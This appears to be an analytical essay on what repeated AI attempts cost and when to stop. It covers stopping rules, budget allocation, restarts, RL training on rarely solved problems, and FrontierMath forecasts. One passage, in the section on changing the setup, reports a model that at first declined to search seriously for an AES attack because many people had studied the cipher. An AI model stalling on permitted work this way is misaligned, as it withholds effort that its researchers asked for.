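At $300 an attempt and a pass rate of 5 percent, a solution costs $6,000 on average if checking is free. About half of searches succeed within 14 attempts, or $4,200, but a 95 percent chance of success requires a budget for 59 attempts, or $17,700. Someone who budgets that much and stops at the first success will spend about $5,700 on average. Running all 59 attempts at once is faster but always costs $17,700.

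If checking costs $200 per attempt, the expected cost rises to $10,000. Checking matters far more for a cheap model with a low pass rate:

| Model | Price of an attempt | Pass rate | Cost per solution, free checking | Cost per solution, $200 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | $300 | 5% | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheap | $3 | 0.2% | $1,500 | $101,500 |

The cheap model needs 500 attempts on average, so it costs a quarter as much as the other model when checking is free, but ten times as much when it isn't. The two models cost the same when a check costs about $9.40, the price of only a few minutes of an expert's time. Retrying with the cheap model therefore saves money mainly when a program does the checking.

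The same reversal appears in the 2024 price comparison by Brown and colleagues. The DeepSeek model had five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite issue, and the stronger models had one. The last column adds the fee of an imaginary reviewer who charges $5 per attempt.

| Model | Attempts | Issues solved | Cost per solved issue | With $5 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1,500 | 29.6% | $0.12 | $85 |
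| GPT-4o | 300 | 24.0% | $0.54 | $21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 300 | 26.7% | $0.64 | $19 |

### What large searches have cost

Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a thousand runs searching the operating system OpenBSD for security flaws cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Anyone who wanted that one flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. The other runs produced several dozen more findings. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found several flaws. An automatic tool confirmed that the flaws were real, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen it accept a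 false one.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, reports two results that each cost roughly $100,000 in computation, but one was much harder to check. The easier one to check was an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, because the researchers could run it from start to finish to confirm that it worked. The other was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. That attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check the argument. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

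If each of them worked 160 hours at $100 an hour, the check cost $32,000, about a third as much as the search. That is tolerable for a single correct result. If the model had produced ten equally convincing arguments and only one had been right, checking them all would have cost $320,000.

Sometimes other people do much of the work that a search requires, and the company running the search can underestimate the total because its budget leaves out their work. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on a programme to find flaws in important software, Anthropic says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, report and fix flaws. Reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious, and 90.6 percent were real. But of about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, only 75 had been fixed, partly because many reports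 were recent. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly.

### When to stop if the pass rate is unknown

In practice nobody knows the pass rate, and each failure is evidence that it is low. If someone did know the rate, past failures would be irrelevant. At a known 5 percent, the 101st attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and if checking is free, each is worth paying $300 for when a solution is worth more than $6,000.

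A stopping rule needs a prior for p. A convenient one is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives p a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

Its average is a/(a + b). The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n, and multiplying the density by this simply replaces b with b + n. So after n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

a / (a + b + n)

If a solution is worth V, the next attempt is worth making while

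V × a / (a + b + n) > c + h

To decide whether to keep trying, one only has to judge whether the next attempt is worth making. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, points out that an unsolved problem becomes less promising with every failure, so an attempt that isn't worth making now won't become so after more failures.

With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the average pass rate under the prior is 10 percent, but there is nearly an even chance that p is below 1 percent. If each attempt costs c = $300 and checking is free, a solution must be worth at least $3,000 to justify the first attempt, $18,000 to justify another after 10 failures, and $78,000 after 50. Each failure raises the required value by c/a, or $1,500.

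If the solution is worth $30,000, the rule is to stop after 18 failures, when the next attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and an expected value of exactly $300. This plan costs at most $5,400 and about $3,900 on average, and it has a 41 percent chance of finding a solution.

The prior can matter as much as the failures. The table compares the prior above with one that has the same average but is much more concentrated near p = 10 percent (a = 2, b = 18). The last column combines the original prior with a 50 percent chance that the problem is impossible.

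| Failures so far | Required value, a = 0.2, b = 1.8 | Required value, a = 2, b = 18 | Required value, even chance of impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $18,000 | $4,500 | about $45,000 |
| 50 | $78,000 | $10,500 | about $238,000 |

After 50 failures, someone who expects a solution to be worth $20,000 should continue under the middle prior, but should have stopped long before under the other priors. One can fit a and b to the model's results on similar problems, as Kazdan and colleagues do for benchmarks. A famous conjecture may have no similar problems, in which case a and b are largely guesses. The value of a solution can be just as uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the roughly $10,000 they expect to spend per solved Erdős conjecture may be modest for an important open problem, but someone else might value the same result at much less.

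### When some answers are better than others

A proof is right or wrong, but an essay or a design can be more or less good, so there is a reason to keep trying after the first acceptable answer. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box costs c to open and contains a random reward, and the player keeps only the best reward found. The best policy for identical boxes is to stop once a reward reaches a threshold τ, chosen so that the expected gain from opening one more box equals its price:

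E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Here v is the reward in the next box. Suppose rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and opening a box costs 1. The threshold is then 10 × ln(10), or about 23, and one box in ten holds a reward above it.

For a pass-or-fail problem, where an attempt earns a reward of V with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes p(V − τ) = c, so τ = V − c/p. The threshold is above zero only if V exceeds c/p, the expected cost of a solution when checking is free.

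The distribution of rewards is usually unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold during the search and err on the high side to avoid stopping too soon. On two sets of ordinary chat requests, their method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer attempts to match the quality reached with a fixed number. They measured quality with a scoring model, so the saving would mean less on tasks where the scores are unreliable. *BEACON* (2025) uses a Bayesian version of the same idea, in which greater uncertainty about the scores is a reason to continue, because the next answer might be far better than any so far.

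### One budget for many problems

With a budget for 30 attempts and three problems with known pass rates of 50, 5 and 0.1 percent, it might seem fair to give each problem ten attempts, or to give the hardest one the most. Both waste money. After k attempts at a problem, one more attempt adds

p × (1 − p)^k

to the expected number of solved problems. This is the chance that all the earlier attempts failed and the new one succeeds. Giving each attempt to the problem where it adds most leads to 6 attempts at the easiest problem, 24 at the middle one and none at the hardest. The expected number of solved problems is 1.69, compared with 1.41 for ten attempts each. The hardest problem should get its first attempt only after the other two have had 86 between them.

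Bae shows that this pattern is general. When people must fix the number of attempts in advance, the best plan gives the most attempts to problems of intermediate difficulty and few or none to hopeless ones. As the budget grows, a problem must have a lower pass rate to count as hopeless. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed use a rule that gives the hardest problems the most attempts. On benchmarks that the model mostly solves, the best such rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over equal shares. On hard benchmarks it achieved at most 13 percent, even though Bae gave it the true pass rates.

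Nobody knows the true pass rates of unsolved problems. If an automatic verifier can confirm each success, the best problem to try next is the unsolved one with the highest estimated chance of success. If every problem has the same prior, that is the one with the fewest failed attempts. This means trying each problem once, dropping any that are solved, and repeating with the rest.

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) reports gains of up to 11 percentage points on mathematics and programming problems, compared with dividing the same total computation equally among them. The basic version of the method is the same round-by-round procedure, so much of the gain probably comes from stopping attempts on problems once they are solved. A refined version gives more attempts to problems on which the model's answers vary, a sign that another attempt might produce something new.

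Doing better than taking turns requires information that distinguishes the problems. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems as a prior. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the small model Pythia-1.4B solved 14 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by taking turns and about 27 percent with this prior. Asking strong models to judge difficulty from the text helped much less, adding at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models. Those judgments matched difficulty for strong models better than difficulty for weak ones. The method also depends on a good verifier, and its benefit almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5 percent of wrong answers.

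Using a prior can also reduce the number of problems solved. On an easier set, a newer model solved 91 percent of the problems when it cycled through them in turn. With a prior from a stronger model, it solved 4 to 11 points fewer, depending on the method, because the few hard problems still worth trying got fewer attempts. Mixing that prior with one that treats all problems alike removed most or all of the loss.

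For open problems, a reasonable plan is to make a few attempts at each and then concentrate on the problems whose failed attempts look most promising. The beta formula counts every failure equally, but a proof with one missing lemma is more encouraging than an attempt that never found an approach. However, someone has to judge which gaps are small, and a missing lemma can be as hard to prove as the original problem is to solve.

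### More attempts or longer ones?

The same tokens can pay for eight short attempts or one attempt eight times as long. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, compare these options by splitting an attempt into two stages: discovering a workable strategy and turning it into a full proof. They divide the budget into blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let α be the chance of discovering a strategy in any one block, and ε(m) the chance of finishing the proof within m blocks, counting the block of discovery. The chance that an attempt of K blocks succeeds is

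s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)^(k−1) × ε(K − k + 1), for k from 1 to K

Each term is the chance of discovering the strategy in block k and then finishing in the blocks that remain.

If the model always finishes a proof in the same block where it finds the strategy, splitting the budget into separate attempts makes no difference. Eight blocks give eight chances of discovery however they are divided, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − α)^8, where α is the chance of discovery per block. If finishing takes longer, splitting lowers the chance of success. For example, if a proof always takes two blocks, a strategy found in the last block of an attempt is useless because the attempt ends before the model can finish.

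| How to spend eight blocks | Blocks in which a discovery is useful | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts of 1 block | 0 | 0% |
| 4 attempts of 2 blocks | 4 | 7.8% |
| 2 attempts of 4 blocks | 6 | 11.4% |
| 1 attempt of 8 blocks | 7 | 13.2% |

Hasan and colleagues tested four models on 57 olympiad-style problems. To measure the second stage separately, they gave each model a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 completed a proof within one block in 162 of 171 runs, and allowing eight blocks raised this only to 168. For GPT-5.5, a longer attempt therefore works about as well as several short ones. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more from extra time to finish. For one long attempt by Opus at each problem, including this stage in the predictions reduced their error from about 7 solved runs out of 171 to about 3.

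Their formula treats the chance of discovery as constant throughout an attempt. If a language model commits to a bad idea early and keeps returning to it, later blocks are worth less than the formula implies and fresh attempts are worth more. Longer attempts may matter more in research than on olympiad problems, because research proofs are longer, and writing them out or formalising them in Lean can use most of the budget.

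### When to abandon a run and begin afresh

Computer scientists studied a similar question long before language models, for programs that make random choices and may finish quickly or run almost forever. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that if one knows how running times vary, the best policy is to restart every run after the same fixed time t. The expected total time is

average time spent per run, with a limit of t / chance that a run succeeds by t

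Suppose a run has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in exactly one hour and otherwise needs 100 hours. A solution then takes 90.1 hours on average without restarts, but only 10 hours with a restart every hour, since each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If every run needs exactly ten hours, no run succeeds if it is restarted after nine. Restarting neither helps nor hurts if success is equally likely in every hour, regardless of the time already spent. This is the case when GPT-5.5 finishes in the same block as the discovery.

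When the running times are unknown, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman recommend runs of lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These 15 runs spend eight units of time on each of the four lengths, so the sequence includes both many short attempts and a few long ones. If the best fixed limit takes an expected total time T, the sequence takes at most T multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. No other method can guarantee substantially better in general.

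For a language model, the unit could be an hour or $50 of tokens. The few published costs of successes suggest that restarting isn't always cheaper. Astra disproved conjecture #74 in all six attempts. Those runs imply an average cost of $159 per success if each run continues to the end, but $234 if any run that reaches $84 without succeeding is stopped and restarted.

Some evidence favours stopping long runs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes that wrong reasoning tends to be longer than right reasoning. Part of this may arise because hard problems produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so a long run on one problem is not necessarily failing. The useful comparison is between continuing that run and starting another one on the same problem. Hasan and colleagues continue an unfinished attempt for m more blocks only if

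s(k + m) − s(k) > (1 − s(k)) × s(m)

The left side is the extra chance of success from extending an attempt that has used k blocks, and the right side is the extra chance from replacing it with a fresh one if it hasn't succeeded. Following this rule did slightly better on average than always continuing or always restarting.

A restart need not discard everything from the failed run. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves that a clean restart is better in a mathematical model where earlier failures contaminate the text that a language model reads on its next try. But some of the failed run's work may be useful. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), software stopped coding runs that seemed likely to fail and started again with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. A completely fresh start raised the success rate only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. The rate rose to 71.8 percent when the new run could inspect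 the old run's edits and choose whether to apply them, without having to follow the old run's reasoning.

For a model that revises one answer in rounds, *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) compares the value of the current answer with the expected value of continuing, minus the cost of the next round. The decision has the same form as for fresh attempts, but the chance of improvement depends on the current answer, so the beta formula does not apply.

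### Change the setup, change the model or wait?

Many failures in a row may be a reason to give up on a prompt rather than on the problem. In the earlier example, a prompt has an even chance of misleading every run and otherwise gives a pass rate of 10 percent. After ten failures, the next attempt's chance of success has fallen from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. A new prompt with its own even chance of being misleading still has a 5 percent chance, so it is the better choice for the same money. If the failures came from the problem itself, changing the wording would help much less.

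A cheap change may have helped in Anthropic's AES search. At first the model declined to look seriously for an improvement, on the grounds that so many people had already studied the cipher. A researcher told it that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and after several more short messages it found the attack. Anthropic did not repeat the search without those messages, so their effect is uncertain, but they cost almost nothing compared with $100,000 of computation.

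A stronger model is worth its higher price if the pass rate increases by a larger factor than the total cost of an attempt, including checking. If checking is free, a model that costs twice as much needs more than twice the pass rate. Expensive checking lowers this threshold because it adds the same amount to the cost of both models. If an attempt costs $300 with one model and $600 with the other, and checking costs $200 for either, the totals are $500 and $800, so the stronger model needs a pass rate more than 1.6 times as high.

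Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a solution. GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved two conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run and Sol solved none. Claude Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The cost of a result can fall even while the best models stay expensive. On the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, the median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This comparison covers one task and two closely related models, so it doesn't establish a general rate of decline.

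Waiting makes sense if the expected saving is larger than the value of having the solution sooner. If a solution costs $6,000 now and will probably cost $3,000 in six months, paying now makes sense only if having it six months earlier is worth at least $3,000. Someone else may also solve the problem first. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures as solved. People who only wanted the answers got them for free by waiting, but anyone who waited and hoped to be first lost the chance.

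### Who can afford to persist?

With $1,000 to spend, a student could buy the following chances of at least one success from the two imaginary models at the start of this section:

| Model | Free checking | $200 per check |
|---|---|---|
| $300 an attempt, pass rate 5% | 3 attempts, 14% | 2 attempts, 10% |
| $3 an attempt, pass rate 0.2% | 333 attempts, 49% | 4 attempts, 0.8% |

With an automatic verifier, the student has an almost even chance of success using the cheap model. Without one, the student is unlikely to succeed with either model. The student could check the answers instead of paying someone, but 333 answers at an hour each would take about eight weeks of full-time work, and many research proofs take far longer than an hour to check.

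A rich organisation can also reduce its risk by working on many problems. Someone who can afford 20 attempts at one problem with a pass rate of 5 percent has a 36 percent chance of ending with nothing. A company that makes 20 attempts at each of 100 such problems can expect about 64 solutions and will almost certainly get more than 50. Both pay the same price per attempt, but only the company can count on its cost per solution being close to the average. Searches like Anthropic's two $100,000 cryptography projects are therefore a much smaller risk for a large laboratory than for a university group that can pay for only one.

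Money doesn't help without access to the model. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. By May 2026, about 50 partners were using it, and the company had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The number of serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded that month was 262 percent above its 2025 level, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But Epoch AI could not separate the effect of a better model from that of the extra spending, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined.

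## Do rarely solved problems become reliably solved by later models?

Waiting for a stronger model is worthwhile only if later models solve problems on which today's models usually fail. Epoch AI argued in October 2025 that if today's models can produce the right ideas for a problem at all, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. If so, the pass@k of current models would predict the pass@1 of later ones.

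The forecast would be exact if one attempt by the new model were as likely to solve a problem as k attempts by the old one. The table shows the result for k = 32.

| Old model's pass rate | New model's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

If the old model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the new model would solve it 80 percent of the time. But the new model would still rarely solve a problem that the old model solves 0.1 percent of the time, and it would still never solve one that the old model has no chance of solving.

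### How training makes a rare success common

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect rare successes to become common. The model attempts many problems, a verifier checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The software can reinforce only what the model produces.

A widely used version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. In each training step, the model makes a group of G attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The software subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

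A = (r − r̄) / σ

The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. The software makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

With one success in 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The success gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. With eight successes, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

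If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the problem teaches the model nothing in that step. The same happens if all 16 succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent" groups. A group in which every attempt fails has a probability of (1 − p)^G:

| Group size | p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% | 99% |
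| 16 | 19% | 44% | 85% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 4% | 53% | 94% |

A single group of attempts that all fail does little harm if training returns to the problem later. A problem with a pass rate of 5 percent has only a 0.03 percent chance of never being solved over ten visits of 16 attempts each. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, however, that chance is 85 percent.

Training on other problems can help too, because problems share steps. In the ten-step example from earlier, practice on easier problems could raise the success rate per step from 50 to 70 percent, which would raise the pass rate from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, even if the model had never earned a reward on this problem. So a model can sometimes improve at a problem without ever solving it, but it needs to succeed sometimes at each of the steps.

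### What filtering discards

Silent groups waste computation, so many training systems remove them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which drops every problem whose attempts all succeeded or all failed and draws new problems until the batch is full. This was mainly because the model always solved a growing number of problems. But with 16 attempts per group, the rule also drops a problem with a 5 percent pass rate 44 percent of the time.

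Dropping a silent group loses nothing in that step, because the group would have had no effect. But the remaining groups underrepresent hard problems. If half the training problems had a pass rate of 50 percent and half had 1 percent, the hard half would supply only 13 percent of the remaining groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling therefore concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty. The same groups would be the only useful ones without the filter, so it neither creates nor corrects this imbalance.

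A permanent filter would do more damage. If developers made eight attempts at each problem before training and deleted every problem with no success, they would lose about two thirds of those with a pass rate of 5 percent. They would also remove impossible and faulty problems, which is useful, but they couldn't tell these apart from rarely solved ones after only eight failures.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that on hard problems, dynamic sampling barely changes the average advantage of right answers but greatly increases the average penalty for wrong ones. A right answer to a hard problem nearly always comes in a mixed group, which the filter keeps. Many wrong answers come in all-wrong groups, where their penalty is zero, and the filter removes those. With 16 attempts per group, the average penalty for the remaining wrong answers is about 1.9 times what it would be without the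 filter at a pass rate of 5 percent, and about 7 times at 1 percent. According to the paper, the model therefore learns more from avoiding its wrong answers than from repeating the rare right one. This is a poor way to learn a hard problem, since most alternatives to a wrong answer are also wrong. The advantages in each group still add up to zero, so the imbalance is in the average per answer, not in the total.

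The evidence on whether dynamic sampling helps overall is mixed. *DAPO* reports that a model reached the same performance faster with it. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that results with dynamic sampling usually count only the steps in which the model learns. There can be five times as many sampling steps, so a method that looks faster may use more attempts.

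### More problems solved, or the same ones more often?

If training only made existing successes more frequent, a trained model should solve only problems that the original model could also solve given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same prompts and up to about 1,024 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

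With one attempt at each problem, the trained models did much better than the base models (the versions before this training), by nearly 30 percentage points in some cases. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts at each. As one training run progressed, the share of problems solved with one attempt rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

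Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since the mathematics problems were graded only on the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. Among school arithmetic problems with a success rate below 5 percent, the base model answered 25 correctly, and at least one attempt had valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with valid reasoning for 23. On a harder competition set, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage. The base models had the same advantage on programming problems, where correct answers are very hard to guess.

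Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training brings out solutions the base model could already produce, and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. A calculation with 100 imaginary problems shows how both effects can occur together.

| | Pass rate on 60 problems | Pass rate on the other 40 | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts | Solved with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
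| Before training | 30% | 2% | 18.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 54.0 | 69.0 | 100.0 |

Training nearly triples the number of problems solved at the first attempt, but after 256 attempts the trained model has solved 31 fewer than the original. It would still solve all of the other 40 with 10,000 attempts. A lower pass@256 therefore shows that some solutions have become rarer, but can't show that they have become impossible. The trained model is still much better for anyone who can make only a few attempts.

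Yue and colleagues also measured how much training turned the base model's coverage into reliability. They subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The difference would be zero if the forecast at the start of this section held perfectly for 256 attempts, but it was large for all six training methods they compared. A high pass@k is a sign of what training could achieve, but one round of training may achieve only part of it.

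### Learning from problems with no early successes

Critics of this conclusion argue that other training methods can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports using a curriculum, which usually starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. As in the ten-step example, practicing on the easier problems can make individual steps reliable enough that the model begins to produce complete solutions to harder ones.

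Training for longer could have the same effect. As a model masters the easier problems, their groups of attempts stop providing a training signal, and more of the useful groups come from harder problems. But in the run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@256 fell as training went on, so more of the same training may not help. They still propose continuing to scale training, along with better exploration and longer interactions between a model and its environment.

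A more direct remedy is to give the model part of a solution. If a model gets each of the ten steps right half the time, giving it the first six as a hint raises its pass rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16. The chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts rises from under 2 percent to 64 percent. Once the model gets each of the last four steps right 90 percent of the time, the trainers can shorten the hint to three steps, and the pass rate will still be about 8 percent. They can keep shortening the hint until the model doesn't need one. The curriculum paper cites a method by Amani and colleagues that reveals part of a worked solution and adapts how much is shown. Such methods need a known solution, so they can't be used directly on open problems, though they may teach steps that open problems require.

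Larger groups need no solution, but they cost more. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives the average number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

Getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50 percent, 20 at 5 percent and about 1,000 at 0.1 percent. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* makes one attempt per problem and returns less often to problems with very high or very low pass rates, which saves computation but gives rarely solved problems fewer attempts.

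Trainers can also reward a set of eight attempts whenever at least one succeeds, which makes the aim pass@8 instead of pass@1. A small increase in the pass rate p then raises the expected reward by 8(1 − p)^7 times that increase. The multiplier is 5.6 at a pass rate of 5 percent and 0.06 at 50 percent, so an improvement on the harder problem counts about 90 times as much. This encourages the model to keep using several approaches rather than settle on the most reliable one. If all eight attempts fail, though, there is still no success to reinforce.

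Besides using reinforcement learning, developers may train later models on more text, make them larger or have them learn from a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models often solved problems beyond the range of their base models. Their result about reinforcement learning is therefore no reason to think that a model's successors will be unable to solve the problems it can't.

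### The outcome of Epoch AI's forecast

FrontierMath results can test the forecast on successive commercial models. In October 2025, the best single run had solved 29 percent of the problems in the lower three tiers, and Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found this believable because models had already solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, so later models would be most of the way to 70 percent if training made them reliable on those problems.

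Epoch AI later reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50 percent, or about 145 of the 290 problems. This was a large improvement, but about 20 fewer than the 165 that the 2025 models had solved between them. Epoch AI didn't say in its announcement how many of the 145 were among those 165, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better reliability.

In June 2026, Epoch AI then corrected or removed 43 percent of the problems in these tiers. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, as its review had suggested, even a perfect mathematician would probably have scored only about 67 percent on the old version. Epoch AI's forecast of 70 percent may therefore have been impossible to meet on the original problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected version, but that doesn't settle whether the original forecast was right.

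The corrections also complicate any count of newly solved problems. A model may have given the right answer in 2025 but been marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. A later model that gives the same answer after the correction would then seem to have solved a new problem.

### Old and new problems on Tier 4

For Tier 4, Epoch AI published a breakdown that is missing for the lower tiers, showing how many of the problems a model solved had been solved before. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before, and four that no model had. The table's figures for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from Epoch AI's totals.

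| Model | Solved before by some model | Never solved before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 of 13 (85%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 17 of 18 (94%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Both models solved nearly all the problems that an earlier model had solved, and few of the rest. This fits the forecast, but it would also happen if the earlier models had solved the easiest problems, some of which may already have had high pass rates. A stricter test would follow only the problems that earlier models had solved in a small share of attempts, for example one to ten percent. Epoch AI could do this with its repeated runs of GPT-5 on the lower tiers.

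Progress came from solving new problems as well as from improved reliability. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record for a single run from nine solved problems to 15, and four of the six additional problems had never been solved by any model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three more than GPT-5.2 Pro, including one that no model had solved before.

Up to this point, the number of problems solved at least once was a good guide to the next model's score. Earlier models had together solved 13 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, and 18 before GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18. After the GPT-5.4 runs, 20 of the 48 problems (42 percent) had been solved at least once, but later models scored far higher. henry gives 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, all on the corrected version.

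The corrections explain part of the jump. About 30 of the 48 problems needed no change, and if all 20 solved problems were among them, models had already solved about two thirds of those 30. Even so, at least 21 of the 41 private problems that remain went from never solved to solved within months, some of them after a correction. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, but models had solved all of them 14 months later.

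Pass@k was therefore better at predicting which problems would be solved next than how many. Even one past success was a strong sign that the next model would solve the problem, but if no attempt had succeeded, that was only weak evidence about what would happen two or three models later.

### Trying failed problems again

Someone who has given up on a problem should therefore try it again with each important new model. Fifty failures with an old model are a good reason not to make a 51st attempt with it, but they are much weaker evidence about a new model if one of its attempts may be worth 32 of the old model's. People can keep a list of failed problems, with the prompt, the verifier and the number of attempts for each. If the verifier is automatic, running each new model on the list takes little human effort.

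One attempt with the new model may not be enough. On the Leipzig questions, newer models with one attempt each missed two that weaker models had solved when given 20. Even Astra missed one Tier 4 problem in the run behind its score. A few attempts at each problem guard against dropping one because of bad luck.

Some problems will remain unsolved. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems partly as a fixed set for tracking later models, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of it. As of July 2026, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques. A problem that requires a new theory may remain unsolved for several more generations of models, but Epoch AI points out that nobody can tell beforehand which problems those are.

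A new model may succeed because its training data contained the answer, which researchers call contamination. A web search can have a similar effect, as when GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved a Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint. Where a correct solution came from hardly matters to someone who only wants the solution, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether models have become better at mathematics, because recalling one answer doesn't help with the next problem.

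Epoch AI can check for one form of contamination because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to only some of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. One would expect the opposite if the model had learned the answers. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. This check can't detect an answer that was already in the mathematical literature.

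Changing the problem is another way to test for recall. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Such checks will become more important for the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, which were all open when Adamczewski and Bloom selected them, because some now have solutions. A model trained on those solutions could prove a conjecture that Astra failed to prove, even if it were no better than Astra at finding proofs.
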